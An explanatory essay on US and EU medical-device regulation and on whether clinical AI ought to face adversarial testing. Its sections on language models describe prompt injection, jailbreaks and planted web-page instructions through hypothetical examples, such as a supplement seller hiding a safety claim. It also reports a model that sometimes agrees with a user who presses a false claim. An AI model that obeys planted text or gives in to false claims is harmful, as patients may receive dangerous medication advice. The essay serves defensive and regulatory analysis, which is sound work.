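# Should adversarial robustness testing be a regulatory precondition for clinical AI?

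## Medical device review and attacks on language models

Clinical AI is software that uses artificial intelligence to diagnose, treat, triage or advise on health, whether its user is a clinician or a patient. Some of it counts as a medical device, and a regulator or certifying body may then have to check it before it can be sold, a step called premarket review. Much other software that gives health advice never goes through this review, including most general-purpose models, which are large models trained for many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Very many people now ask these models about symptoms and medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for an advisory committee, states that developers generally do not offer such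 models for use as a device, which is the main reason most are not reviewed. Other companies adapt the models into products, some of which may be devices.

The gap between the rules for medical devices and those for general-purpose chatbots is widest in security. In the United States, the maker of a medical device that can connect to the internet must show the FDA how it protects the device against attack, and the agency expects evidence from testers who tried to break in. A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot usually doesn't have to give the FDA any such evidence. But an attacker may need only to write the right text to manipulate a chatbot, and researchers have used such text to make language models recommend dangerous treatments.

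Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps behaving acceptably when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Testers assess it through adversarial testing, also called red teaming, in which they deliberately try to make the model fail. If such tests were a precondition for clinical AI, regulators would require them before permitting a product's sale. The United States and the European Union grant that permission in quite different ways.

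### How a device reaches the market

FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices have minimal potential for harm. An elastic bandage, for example, is a class I device and normally needs no premarket review. Class III devices sustain life, are surgically implanted, or could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Class II devices fall between the two in risk. Makers in every class generally have to register with the agency, follow good manufacturing practice and label their products properly. Most class II devices also need a premarket submission, as class III devices generally do.

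Makers of low- to moderate-risk devices usually submit a 510(k), named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker picks a device already legally on sale, the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it in intended use, technology and, where needed, performance. Comparison is not enough for high-risk devices, which need premarket approval. This "relies on an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness", according to FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. A 510(k) still requires extensive documentation, and the average submission now runs to over 1,000 pages, more than double its length in 2009.

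A new kind of device may have no predicate. If its risk is low to moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to classify the new type. Once the FDA grants the request, the device can serve as a predicate for later 510(k) submissions, as the National Law Review explains.

A 510(k) compares a new device with a predicate, so if the predicate never underwent adversarial testing, matching it proves little about resistance to attacks unless a separate rule requires that evidence. The FDA could require such testing through De Novo. When it classifies a new type of device, it can attach special controls, which are requirements specific to that type, and later makers who use the device as a predicate must meet them too. But the agency warns that more oversight than a device's risk warrants adds cost, delays patients' access and diverts its staff from high-risk or novel products.

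Europe has no central agency that reviews medical devices as the FDA does. The European Union's Medical Devices Regulation divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. The maker of a class I device mostly assesses the product itself, drawing up technical documentation and declaring that the product conforms to the rules before selling it. For the higher classes, the maker must use a notified body, which the European Commission's *Notified bodies* defines as an organisation that a member state (or another country, under special agreements) has designated to assess products before they go on the market. MedTech Dive counted 51 notified bodies for medical devices as of October 2025.

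The maker chooses and pays its notified body, so it may be tempted to look for a lenient one, and the body may be tempted to be lenient to keep the client. To limit this, the European Union's regulation bars makers from applying to two bodies at once for the same assessment, makes them disclose earlier refusals, and requires the body and its staff to be free of financial pressure. The notified body audits the maker's quality system and examines technical documentation, often for only a sample of products in the middle risk classes. If the documentation leaves doubts, the body can run tests or ask the maker to run them. A certificate lasts at most five years, with an audit at least once a year, and the maker must submit planned changes to an approved design for approval. This could be a heavy burden for a product whose underlying language model changes every few months.

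Rule 11 of the regulation's classification rules covers software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Other software, apart from some monitoring software, is in class I. Read literally, the rule puts much of the software that gives medical advice in the higher classes, because bad advice about medicines can cause death.

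This may change under a reform of the device rules that the European Commission proposed in December 2025. *Don't change course based on proposed MDR, IVDR reforms*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, reported that the new Rule 11 would put software in class I by default and list exceptions that move it to a higher class. An expert quoted by RAPS said the vast majority of medical device software now on the market is in class IIa or above. For any product that stayed in class I under the new rule, the maker's own declaration would generally replace a notified body's assessment. The reform is still being negotiated. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, recorded broad support among member states for the aims and some caution about the cumulative effect of the simplifications.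 The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on December 3, 2026, according to TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations that has an interest in the outcome. The full Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

### Binding law and guidance

A rule that makers must test before they sell could be placed in a statute, a regulation or agency guidance, and that choice determines whether it is binding. In the United States, statutes passed by Congress, such as the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the regulations the FDA issues under them are binding. The FDA also publishes guidance, which explains how it interprets the law and what it would like to see. FDA's *Guidances* says companies should treat these documents as recommendations except where they cite a specific legal requirement. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) states that guidance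 documents "do not legally bind the public or FDA".

Companies still have good reason to follow guidance, because they can learn from it what reviewers will look for. A company may use another method, but must satisfy the agency that the method meets the law. For connected devices, Congress wrote the basic security duty into statute, and FDA guidance describes the tests the agency expects. Europe has a similar split between law and guidance. The Medical Devices Regulation binds companies directly in every member state, and notified bodies must consider official guidance when applying the regulation.

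People who want adversarial testing as a precondition may want legislators to create a new duty, or may only want the FDA to issue guidance on what its reviewers will expect to see. Guidance is much easier to obtain than legislation. It is also easier to revise, which suits a field where methods of attack change quickly. But guidance cannot create a duty that the statute lacks, and it has little effect on products that never come up for review.

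### The parts of a health assistant

A health assistant is made of several parts, though it looks to the user like a single thing that answers questions. The central part is a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The product's developer writes standing instructions for the model, often called the system prompt, which might tell it to answer questions about medicines, use plain language, and send anyone with chest pain to an emergency service. The user's message comes after these instructions. Other software may then look for relevant documents, such as a page from a drug reference or a note in the patient's record, and add them to the text. The model may also output a request for a tool, such as a web search, and the surrounding software then runs the search and adds the results. Filters may screen the input and the output.

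The model writes its answer from one long sequence of text that contains the developer's instructions, the user's question, the documents and the search results. Markers separate these parts, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. But only training makes the model treat them differently, and it sometimes follows a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction.

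Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, trace the threats to such systems in health care both before and after they enter use. Set against the parts of an assistant, the openings look like this:

| Part | Who supplies it | How an attacker could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's developer | Slip false material into the training data, or alter a freely downloadable model before a company adopts it |
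| Developer instructions | The product's maker | Coax the model into revealing them, then use them to plan a better attack |
| User messages | The patient or clinician | Type text that overrides the instructions or gets round the safety rules |
| Retrieved documents | Clinics, websites, users themselves | Plant instructions in a page, a letter or an imported note |
| Tools | The product's maker and outside services | Steer the model into using a tool for something the maker never intended |

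Tampering with the model itself is particularly hard to catch, because a corrupted model can score as well as a clean one on standard benchmarks. When a model has tools, the damage depends on what the maker lets it do with them. An assistant that can only read a medication list can give bad advice about it, but one that can edit the list can put the wrong drug on it. Goh and colleagues therefore want a clinician to approve such changes before they take effect.

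### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction, contrary to the developer's instructions. In direct injection, the user types that text. For example, a company might instruct its recipe chatbot to discuss only cooking. A user then tells the chatbot to ignore that instruction and write a poem about trains, and it does.

In indirect injection, the text arrives inside a document, web page or tool result that the model reads. For example, the owner of a gardening site could add a line, in white text on a white background, asking any AI that reads the page to end its summary with a fact about penguins. If someone then asks an assistant how to prune roses and it consults the page, its answer may end with that fact. The user wrote nothing unusual and cannot see where the fact came from. Goh and colleagues point out that in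 health care, a clinical note imported from elsewhere could contain the same sort of instruction. An image can also carry one.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to break its safety rules, often through role-play or by claiming that the request is fictional. For example, a homework helper for children might have a rule against swearing but swear when a pupil asks it to play a bad-tempered pirate in a school play.

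Direct injection and jailbreaks overlap because the user types the attack in both, and people often use the terms interchangeably. They differ in what they override. Direct injection overrode the developer's instructions about the recipe chatbot's job, while the jailbreak overrode the homework helper's rule about harm. For a patient, it matters more who the attacker is. Someone who jailbreaks a health chatbot to get a dangerous answer at least knows that something odd has happened, but a patient affected by an indirect injection gets what looks like ordinary advice.

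### A fictional medication assistant

A hypothetical company of fifteen people makes a medication assistant for patients. It pays another firm for access to a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other products are built on, rather than training its own. The company wrote the instructions, the interface and a few filters. Patients upload records such as discharge letters, prescription lists and laboratory results, and ask questions about their medicines. The assistant reads the records, searches the web and answers in plain language. It cannot prescribe, order drugs or change a record.

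A man who takes a blood thinner asks the assistant whether he can add a herbal supplement for his mood. The assistant finds the blood thinner in his discharge letter, searches for the supplement, reads three web pages and writes him a paragraph. The model's developer, the small company, whoever wrote the letter and the owners of the three pages all influenced that paragraph. If a seller of the supplement owns one of those pages and has hidden an instruction in it to call the product safe alongside any drug, the answer may repeat the claim. The man would have no reason to doubt it. The company might never hear of it, and could not easily find out why the model followed the hidden instruction, since, as FDA notes, firms that build on a foundation model may struggle to learn how its developer trained it or on what data.

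Whether the assistant would count as a medical device depends on its intended use. FDA has considered a similar app, in which the user enters a herb and a drug and gets a summary of any interactions reported in the literature. The agency generally does not actively regulate such an app without generative AI, because the risk is low. A generative AI version with the same stated purpose could, without enough control over its output, report interactions that do not exist or direct the patient to a different combination of herb and drug.

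## Threat modeling and penetration testing of connected medical devices

If the medication assistant were a medical device, it would almost certainly also be a cyber device, which US law defines as a device with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. The assistant's maker would have to follow security rules that developed around pumps, monitors and implants.

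Attacks on hospitals are a large part of the reason for these rules. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), its main guidance on the subject, cites the WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospital systems and medical devices around the world. Ransomware encrypts files and makes the systems that rely on them unusable. The guidance also cites a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. Such attacks can harm patients without targeting them, because they delay diagnosis and treatment.

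### The duties in Section 524B

Congress added Section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect on March 29, 2023. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, defines a cyber device as one that can connect to the internet, has technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats, and includes software that its sponsor, the company making the submission, has validated, installed or authorized. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA, may exempt particular types of device.

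The FDA reads the second condition as covering any device that could connect to the internet, whether or not the maker intended it to. A USB port is enough, even if technicians use it only briefly during servicing. Under this reading, nearly all electronic devices with a data port or a radio would meet the condition.

The sponsor of a cyber device must give the FDA a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale. The plan must include coordinated vulnerability disclosure, meaning procedures for receiving reports from outside researchers and telling users about the weaknesses they find. The sponsor must also design, develop and maintain processes that provide "a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure". The FDA interprets "related systems" to include the servers that send updates and the device's connection to a hospital's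 network.

The sponsor has a separate duty to make updates available. It must release updates for known vulnerabilities that are unacceptable but less urgent on a regular cycle that it can justify, and updates for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside that cycle. It can meet this duty even if some hospitals don't install the updates.

The sponsor must also provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components. The Secretary can add further requirements by regulation.

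All these duties apply only to anyone who submits a device for premarket review, so Section 524B does not cover makers of devices that are exempt from review. According to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the section also does not apply to submissions made before March 29, 2023, but it does apply if the maker later changes the device in a way that requires a new review.

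In Section 524B, Congress requires a reasonable assurance of cybersecurity but does not mention threat modeling or penetration testing. The FDA recommends penetration testing as one way to provide that assurance, so the claim that US regulators require it is only partly accurate.

### The FDA's guidance of February 2026

The FDA issued its first final guidance on cybersecurity in premarket submissions in 2014 and companion guidance on devices already on sale in 2016. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the latest premarket guidance, lists new editions in 2023, 2025 and 2026. RAPS's *FDA replaces cybersecurity guidance for medical devices, again* covered the June 2025 edition, which the FDA replaced about seven months later.

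The latest edition made few changes of substance. It replaced references to the FDA's old quality regulation with references to the new one (Al-Faruque, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, 2026). The agency used a procedure meant for minor changes and clarifications (DLA Piper, *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance to align with quality management*, 2026). The new regulation is binding. It incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for how device makers manage design, suppliers and corrections, and requires them to validate their software and manage risk.

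The guidance covers more devices than Section 524B does. It applies to any device with software, including devices that never connect to a network and devices exempt from premarket review. The FDA expects more documentation where the security risk is greater. An unconnected thermometer needs little documentation, but a thermometer in a system that automatically controls treatment needs much more.

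The work starts with threat modeling, in which the maker systematically lists who might attack the device, by what route, with what access and to what effect. The FDA recommends doing this throughout design and for the whole system, including the supply chain, maintenance and disposal. The maker should state its assumptions, and the FDA recommends assuming that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or resend any message on it. Makers may choose their own threat modeling method if they explain the choice.

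The maker then assesses the risk of each threat. In ordinary safety work, engineers estimate how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. The FDA considers it impossible to estimate the likelihood of an attack from past data, so it recommends judging exploitability instead, meaning how easily someone could use the weakness. A software fault may be acceptable if it occurs only occasionally in normal use, but unacceptable if an attacker who learns what triggers it could make it happen continuously. The agency also expects weaknesses to become easier to exploit as a device ages, so a maker should not dismiss one just because only a skilled tester could exploit it.

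To show how the device resists these threats, the maker draws up what the FDA calls architecture views, which are diagrams with explanatory text. The agency recommends at least four kinds:

- A global system view covers the device and everything it connects to, inside and outside the hospital.
- A multi-patient harm view explains how the maker would prevent or respond to an attack on many devices at once. The FDA's example is a ward where every bedside monitor restarts together and there are too few staff to watch all the patients.
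- An updatability and patchability view follows a software update from the maker's server to the device, including any equipment on the way that the maker does not control.
- Security use case views cover each function through which an attack could affect safety, such as programming the device or sounding an alarm.

If a later change to the device needs a new submission, the amount of security evidence required depends on the change. New encryption or a new connection requires full documentation. A shorter statement is enough for changes the FDA lists as unlikely to affect security, including a change to an algorithm that doesn't alter the software's structure or connections. This rule is reasonable for most devices, but it would suit a language model poorly, since a new model can respond differently to the same attack.

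### Security tests and the test report

The FDA recommends four types of security testing. The device maker should show that it implemented each security requirement and that each protection works against the threat it was meant to stop. The other two types are vulnerability testing and penetration testing, in which testers look for problems the designers may have missed.

Vulnerability testing includes several techniques, many of them automated. In fuzz testing, for example, a program sends the device large amounts of malformed or unexpected data to check whether the device handles it properly. Testers also scan for known weaknesses, analyze the code for built-in or easily guessed passwords, and check whether an attacker could combine several weaknesses in sequence to do something that none would allow alone.

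Penetration testing is an authorized attempt to break into a system to find exploitable weaknesses. Its results depend on the testers' skill, so the FDA recommends that the report describe the testers' expertise and their independence from the people who designed the device, as well as what they tested, how long they spent, which methods they used and what they found. The testers can be the maker's own employees, though the agency notes that outside testers may sometimes be necessary. If an outside firm did the work, the maker should submit the firm's original report and add its own assessment of the findings, with reasons for any that it has decided not to fix or to leave for a later release.

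The guidance sets no minimum duration for a penetration test and no passing score for the device. A report on two days of work by one junior tester would contain all the recommended elements, and the reviewer would have to find it inadequate. MDIC, a public-private partnership that includes the FDA, has published a consensus method for penetration testing of medical devices to give makers and testing firms a common reference. The FDA also recommends repeating security tests after a device goes on sale, at intervals based on risk, such as once a year.

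### Why makers follow guidance that does not bind them

The table separates what Section 524B requires for cyber devices from what the FDA recommends.

| Subject | Section 524B | FDA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found after sale | Requires a plan | Recommends naming the staff responsible, the sources they monitor and the timeline for patches |
| Security of the device and related systems | Requires processes that give reasonable assurance | Recommends a threat model, a risk assessment, architecture views and tests |
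| Updates | Requires them, urgently for critical vulnerabilities | Recommends tracking how long patches take |
| Software bill of materials | Requires it | Recommends a machine-readable format and an end-of-support date for each component |
| Penetration testing | Does not mention it | Recommends it, with a report |

Makers may depart from the recommendations, but few would want to. The electronic form for a 510(k) has a cybersecurity section, and the FDA puts a submission on hold if the answers are inaccurate or the relevant attachments are missing. After that stage, reviewers can ask for more evidence and reject the device if they don't get it. The guidance gives the example of software that runs alarms at a nursing station and lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat. If the maker could not supply adequate data, the FDA would probably find the software not substantially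 equivalent to its predicate, and the maker could not sell it on the basis of that submission.

Jung and Son (2026), in *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, compared the rules in South Korea, the United States and the European Union. They concluded that guidance in all three is formally nonbinding, but makers have to follow it in practice to get a device authorized. They based this on their reading of ten documents, not a count of refused submissions, but one of them is a regulatory consultant with experience preparing submissions in all three places, which gives the claim some support.

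Makers also have reasons to take security seriously after the device is on sale. Failing to meet the duties on secure processes and updates is a prohibited act under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and can lead to court action. A device whose labeling gives inadequate security information may count as misbranded, which is also illegal. The FDA has begun to cover cybersecurity in its inspections too. Its new manual for inspectors, in effect since February 2, 2026, has a section on it, according to Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy.

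Companies that sell to the government also face risk under the False Claims Act, which lets the United States recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits false claims for payment, and lets whistleblowers sue on its behalf. In July 2025 the Department of Justice announced that Illumina, which makes genetic sequencing machines, would pay $9.8 million to settle allegations under the Act. The government alleged that Illumina had sold federal agencies machines with security vulnerabilities and had misrepresented its compliance with security standards. The settlement did not establish that Illumina was liable. The government's case did not depend on anyone having hacked a machine, so a manufacturer could face a claim over poor security before any attack occurs.

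### The European rules

In the European Union, the binding security requirements are in Annex I of the Medical Devices Regulation, which lists the general safety and performance requirements for all devices. The security provisions are brief, and none mentions threat modeling or penetration testing. Section 17.2 requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of risk management, information security, verification and validation. Section 17.4 requires them to set minimum requirements for hardware, networks and IT security, including protection against unauthorized access. Section 18.8 covers unauthorized access to the device itself, and section 23.4 requires the instructions for use to include the minimum IT requirements.

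*Guidance on Cybersecurity for medical devices* (2019), from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), recommends eight practices over the life of a product, from specifying security requirements to managing updates. One is security testing, to confirm that the product meets all those requirements and stays secure when used as intended. The MDCG, which consists of representatives of the EU member states, revised the document in July 2020. The guidance states that it is not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of the law.

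The phrase "state of the art" in the regulation also gives weight to technical standards. IEC 81001-5-1, an international standard from 2021, sets out security activities for the life cycle of health software. Its testing clauses cover the same four types of test as the FDA's guidance, including penetration testing, and also address how independent testers should be from developers. The FDA lists IEC 81001-5-1 among the standards that may partly meet its testing recommendations, so a company that follows it can use much of the same work in Europe and the United States.

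The MDCG pays more attention than the FDA to the harm that too much security can cause. Weak access controls might let an attacker change how an implanted heart device works, but strict controls could stop doctors from getting into the device immediately in an emergency. A screen that goes blank when nobody is using it may protect a patient's privacy, but this would be dangerous if the screen displays vital signs during a procedure. The MDCG therefore recommends that manufacturers check how each security measure affects safety and how each safety measure affects security.

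The MDCG also advises hospitals to install patches, control access to their networks and report suspected attacks to the manufacturer, and patients to choose good passwords. But it acknowledges that the regulation puts legal obligations only on manufacturers, and it advises them to design devices that do not rely on the hospital's security.

### A networked infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers medicine into a patient's vein at a set rate. Suppose a manufacturer designs one that connects to a hospital's wireless network. Nurses can set the rate at the bedside, and a hospital server can change it by sending the pump a message. Each message carries a cryptographic signature, so the pump can verify that the server sent it and that nobody has altered it.

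In its threat model, the manufacturer considers an attacker who has entered the hospital's network through an infected office computer. The attacker doesn't have the keys to sign messages, but can record genuine ones and resend them. One morning, the server sends a pump a signed command to deliver morphine at four milliliters an hour. By the afternoon the patient needs less, and a nurse lowers the rate to one. The attacker then resends the morning's message. Its signature is still valid, so the pump returns to four, and the patient's breathing may slow dangerously. Security engineers call this a replay attack. Encryption alone does not prevent it, because the attacker can resend the message without reading it.

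The manufacturer rates the threat as unacceptable because the attack needs only ordinary network tools and could kill someone. It decides to put a unique number in each message and program the pump to reject any message whose number it has seen before. In an appendix that Innolitics transcribes, the FDA recommends this sort of protection for critical communications, including potentially harmful commands.

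The manufacturer then hires an outside firm, which gets two pumps, a server and three weeks to attack them. The testers record and resend some messages, and the pump rejects every one. Then they unplug the pump, remove its battery and restart it. The pump kept its list of used numbers in memory that loses its contents without power, so it now accepts a message from the day before. The design was sound, but the programmers had not accounted for restarts.

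The manufacturer changes the pump so that it stores the last number in permanent memory and a nurse must press a button on it before a message from the server can raise the rate. The button follows the FDA's advice to require a physical action where an unauthorized command could cause harm. But it might delay treatment, so the manufacturer's safety team checks that nurses can still raise the rate by hand immediately. The testers repeat the attack and it fails. They can be confident about this result because there is an exact rule for what the pump should do with an old message.

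The manufacturer's submission includes the threat model, which covers the replay attack, and the risk ratings before and after the changes. A security use case view shows the path of a message from the server to the pump and marks each point where the software checks it. The multi-patient harm view covers an attack in which someone records messages to every pump in the hospital and resends them all at once. The submission also includes the testing firm's original report, which describes the successful attack, and an account of the fix and the second test. References link these documents so that a reviewer can trace the threat to the requirement, the control and the test result.

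If someone had found the flaw only after the pump went on sale, the manufacturer would have had to decide whether it was a critical vulnerability that could cause uncontrolled risks. A flaw that lets an attacker change a morphine dose very likely would qualify. Section 524B would then require the manufacturer to release a patch as soon as possible, without waiting for the next regular update. The pump would also have to verify the patch's signature, or an attacker could use a false update to take control of the pump.

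### Software from other companies

The pump probably runs some software that its manufacturer did not write. The wireless chip may come with its supplier's code, the operating system may be a commercial product, and the encryption may come from an open-source library that volunteers maintain. A flaw in any of these can affect many products. The FDA mentions URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, two sets of vulnerabilities in widely used components that raised safety concerns about a broad range of devices.

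The company that submits the device is responsible to the FDA for all of this software, including any mistake a supplier makes in the pump's wireless code. Section 524B puts its duties only on the sponsor, and the binding quality regulation requires manufacturers to have controls that ensure suppliers meet their requirements.

The software bill of materials is the main tool for managing this. For each component, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer report whether the supplier still maintains the software and when support will end. The manufacturer should also identify all known vulnerabilities in the components, describe how it discovered them, assess how each could affect the device's safety and security, and explain how it controls the risk. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited, and the manufacturer should design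 any of these out of the device. When researchers announce a new flaw in the wireless code, the manufacturer can check its bills of materials to find which products contain that code.

Even with the list, the manufacturer may have to wait for the supplier to patch the flaw, because many suppliers keep their source code secret. The FDA does not ask for the source code, but it recommends that submissions include a plan for updating or replacing a component if support ends. One option is escrow, in which an independent third party holds a copy of the source code. A manufacturer can negotiate for the right to get that copy if the supplier stops supporting the software before the device reaches the end of its life. The supplier must agree to this, and a small device maker may have little to bargain with.

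The manufacturer can also pass some of the remaining risk to the user, for example by telling hospitals to put the pump behind a firewall. The FDA accepts this only when the manufacturer has assessed the risk and explained it to users, and it advises manufacturers to consider whether the user can handle the task. A hospital with a security team may be able to, but a patient who uses the pump at home probably can't.

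Installation raises a similar problem, because a contractor often connects the device to the hospital's network. In Europe, according to the MDCG, the manufacturer is responsible for the result if it hired the contractor. If the hospital hired the contractor, the hospital has to ensure that the installed device is secure.

### Evidence of results

It is hard to tell whether these rules have made devices more secure, partly because of how regulators collect data. Jung and Son found that in South Korea, the United States and the European Union, the duty to report an incident depends largely on harm to patients. Companies often handle vulnerabilities and near misses through separate security processes. So even if penetration testing had prevented many attacks that would not have hurt anyone, the incident reports would hardly change. The categories in incident databases are also coarse. A report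 may describe a fault only as a "computer software problem", so researchers cannot separate attacks from ordinary bugs.

Counting known vulnerabilities would also be inconclusive, because a rise might mean that devices had become less secure or that more people were looking for flaws. The rules encourage more searching by requiring manufacturers to monitor for vulnerabilities and set up procedures for disclosing them.

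Better measures are the share of identified vulnerabilities that manufacturers have patched, the time they take to produce a patch, and the time until devices in use have received it. The FDA recommends that manufacturers track all three, and manufacturers report them to the agency in premarket submissions and in the annual reports for high-risk devices. If the FDA published these figures in aggregate, researchers could find out whether patching has become faster since 2023. Any effect on hospitals would still take years to appear, because Section 524B applies only to new submissions and many older devices are still in use.

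## How adversarial robustness differs from device cybersecurity

An infusion pump can follow an exact rule for handling old messages, but nobody can write such a rule for everything a patient might ask a medication assistant. Before testers attack a language model, they have to decide which answers count as failures and which attacks are feasible.

### The formal definition

Researchers developed the usual definition of adversarial robustness for programs that classify images, but it also fits text. Let x be an input, such as a patient's question together with the records and web pages that the assistant reads. Let y be the right answer and f(x) the model's answer. A loss function L gives each answer a number, which is higher for worse answers. Developers usually try to make the average loss low:

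E[L(f(x), y)]

Here E means the average over the inputs that the model receives in normal use. An attacker, however, chooses the input. If A(x) is the set of all inputs that the attacker could put in place of x, the worst-case loss is:

E[max over x′ in A(x) of L(f(x′), y)]

For each original input, the attacker picks the replacement that does the most damage. The formula averages this damage over all the original inputs, so it describes the worst attack on a typical patient.

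Suppose the loss is 1 for a dangerous answer and 0 for any other. A company asks its assistant 1,000 questions and gets 10 dangerous answers, so the average loss is 0.01. It then lets an attacker add any one of fifty sentences to a web page the assistant reads. For 300 of the questions, at least one of the sentences leads to a dangerous answer. The worst-case loss is therefore 0.3, even if only one of the fifty sentences works for each of those questions.

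Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a version of this formula to train image classifiers. They let the attacker change every pixel by a small amount, so the picture would look the same to a person. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits classified more than 89% of images correctly, but their network for small photographs got only 46% right. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), a thesis, uses a more general definition in which the attacker's options can be any set of inputs. This definition is necessary for text because an attacker can add whole paragraphs.

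A(x) is the threat model in mathematical form. The attacker in the pump example could resend recorded messages but could not sign new ones, so A(x) contained only the recorded messages. If a supplement seller owns one of the three web pages that the medication assistant reads, A(x) contains every input that differs from x only in that page's text. If the attacker is the user, A(x) contains any question and any uploaded document. Enlarging the set can raise the worst-case loss but never lower it, so a claim that a model is robust means little unless it specifies the set.

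With images, researchers had a natural way to limit the set of attacks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack, because the right answer changes too. They see no comparable limit for jailbreaks, since a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the user types. Health advice is more like the image case, because the right answer depends on the patient. If an attacker deletes the blood thinner from a man's discharge letter, the assistant may correctly conclude from the letter that a supplement is safe, even though it is not safe for him. Making the model more robust would not fix this, so the clinic has to protect the letter from tampering.

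Testers can rarely calculate the worst-case loss, because they would have to try every input in A(x). Each successful attack proves that the worst-case loss is at least a certain size. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that proving it is no larger requires a mathematical guarantee called a certificate. Rando and colleagues see little hope of defenses with this kind of principled basis for language models, because neither the harm nor the set of attacks has a formal definition. For now, adversarial testing can reveal failures in clinical AI but cannot rule them out.

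### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Ordinary accuracy is how often a model answers typical questions correctly. In the easiest case, the man on a blood thinner asks clearly about his supplement, his records are complete, and the web pages are honest. Average loss measures how well the assistant does on questions like this.

Stability means that the advice stays the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter, and stays sensible when information is missing. A stable assistant would give the man the same advice if he misspelled the supplement's name, and if he uploaded a letter without its second page, it would ask about that page.

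Resistance to misleading but innocent input matters when the input contains false information that nobody put there to make the model fail. For example, the man might write that the supplement is natural and so cannot interact with anything, or his prescription list might still include a drug he stopped taking last year.

Adversarial robustness, as the worst-case formula defines it, is resistance to a deliberate attacker. The supplement seller can try many versions of a hidden instruction and keep the one that works best. This search can produce inputs far more damaging than anything in a sample of ordinary mistakes.

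Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, use the term "adversarial robustness" more broadly, to include resistance to accidental changes such as text deleted by mistake. Of the more than 50 biomedical foundation models they examined, about 31% had no robustness assessment. The most common evidence, for a third of the models, was consistent performance on several datasets. That is mostly accuracy measured several times, and they note that it guarantees little because the relationship between the datasets is generally unknown.

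Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose a patient reads online that the supplement is safe with blood thinners and repeats this to the assistant. The input is misleading but innocent because the patient believes it, even if the seller invented the claim to deceive customers. Testers can collect the most widespread false claims and check whether the assistant corrects them. But suppose the seller has worked out which wording fools the assistant and posts it with advice to paste it into a health app. The patient is still innocent, but the seller is now attacking the model through the patient, so testers would need to search for the most effective wording, as the seller did.

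A patient may also insist on a false claim until the model agrees. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a published report on the model's tests, compares how often the company's models end up agreeing with a user who presses a false claim. Opus 5 did so more often than two of the company's other models and less often than the rest of its recent ones. A worried parent who rephrases a question until the answer is reassuring means no harm, but is searching for a failure much as an attacker would. Testers should therefore include repeated and insistent questions even if they expect no attackers.

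### Penetration testing and adversarial testing step by step

In a penetration test, it is usually clear what counts as a finding, because the pump either accepts the old message or rejects it. With a language model, someone has to decide whether a paragraph of advice is harmful, and testers with thousands of answers often leave this to another language model, called a judge. Rando and colleagues describe several weaknesses of this method. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless, and attackers can fool judges. If a company screens its product's output with a filter similar to the judge, the product may score almost perfectly because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers. Clinicians therefore also need to review medical answers. A finding is easier to recognize when the attacker wants the model to act, because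 testers can check a log to see whether the assistant sent an email.

A single successful attack also proves less about an AI model than about a conventional device. Replaying one command was enough to show that the pump had a flaw, but a model's bad answer may be a rare accident or may recur nearly every time. Testers have to repeat the attempt to estimate the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful output they have defined.

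Prompt injection may be harder to patch than older software flaws. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older attack on websites whose databases take commands in a language called SQL. If a site builds its commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types, the visitor can type a command and the database will run it. Programmers solved this with parameterized queries, which keep the visitor's text separate so that the database never treats it as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and other text. David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fully fix prompt injection. He advises them to reduce the risk, and not to use a language model where they can't tolerate the risk that remains.

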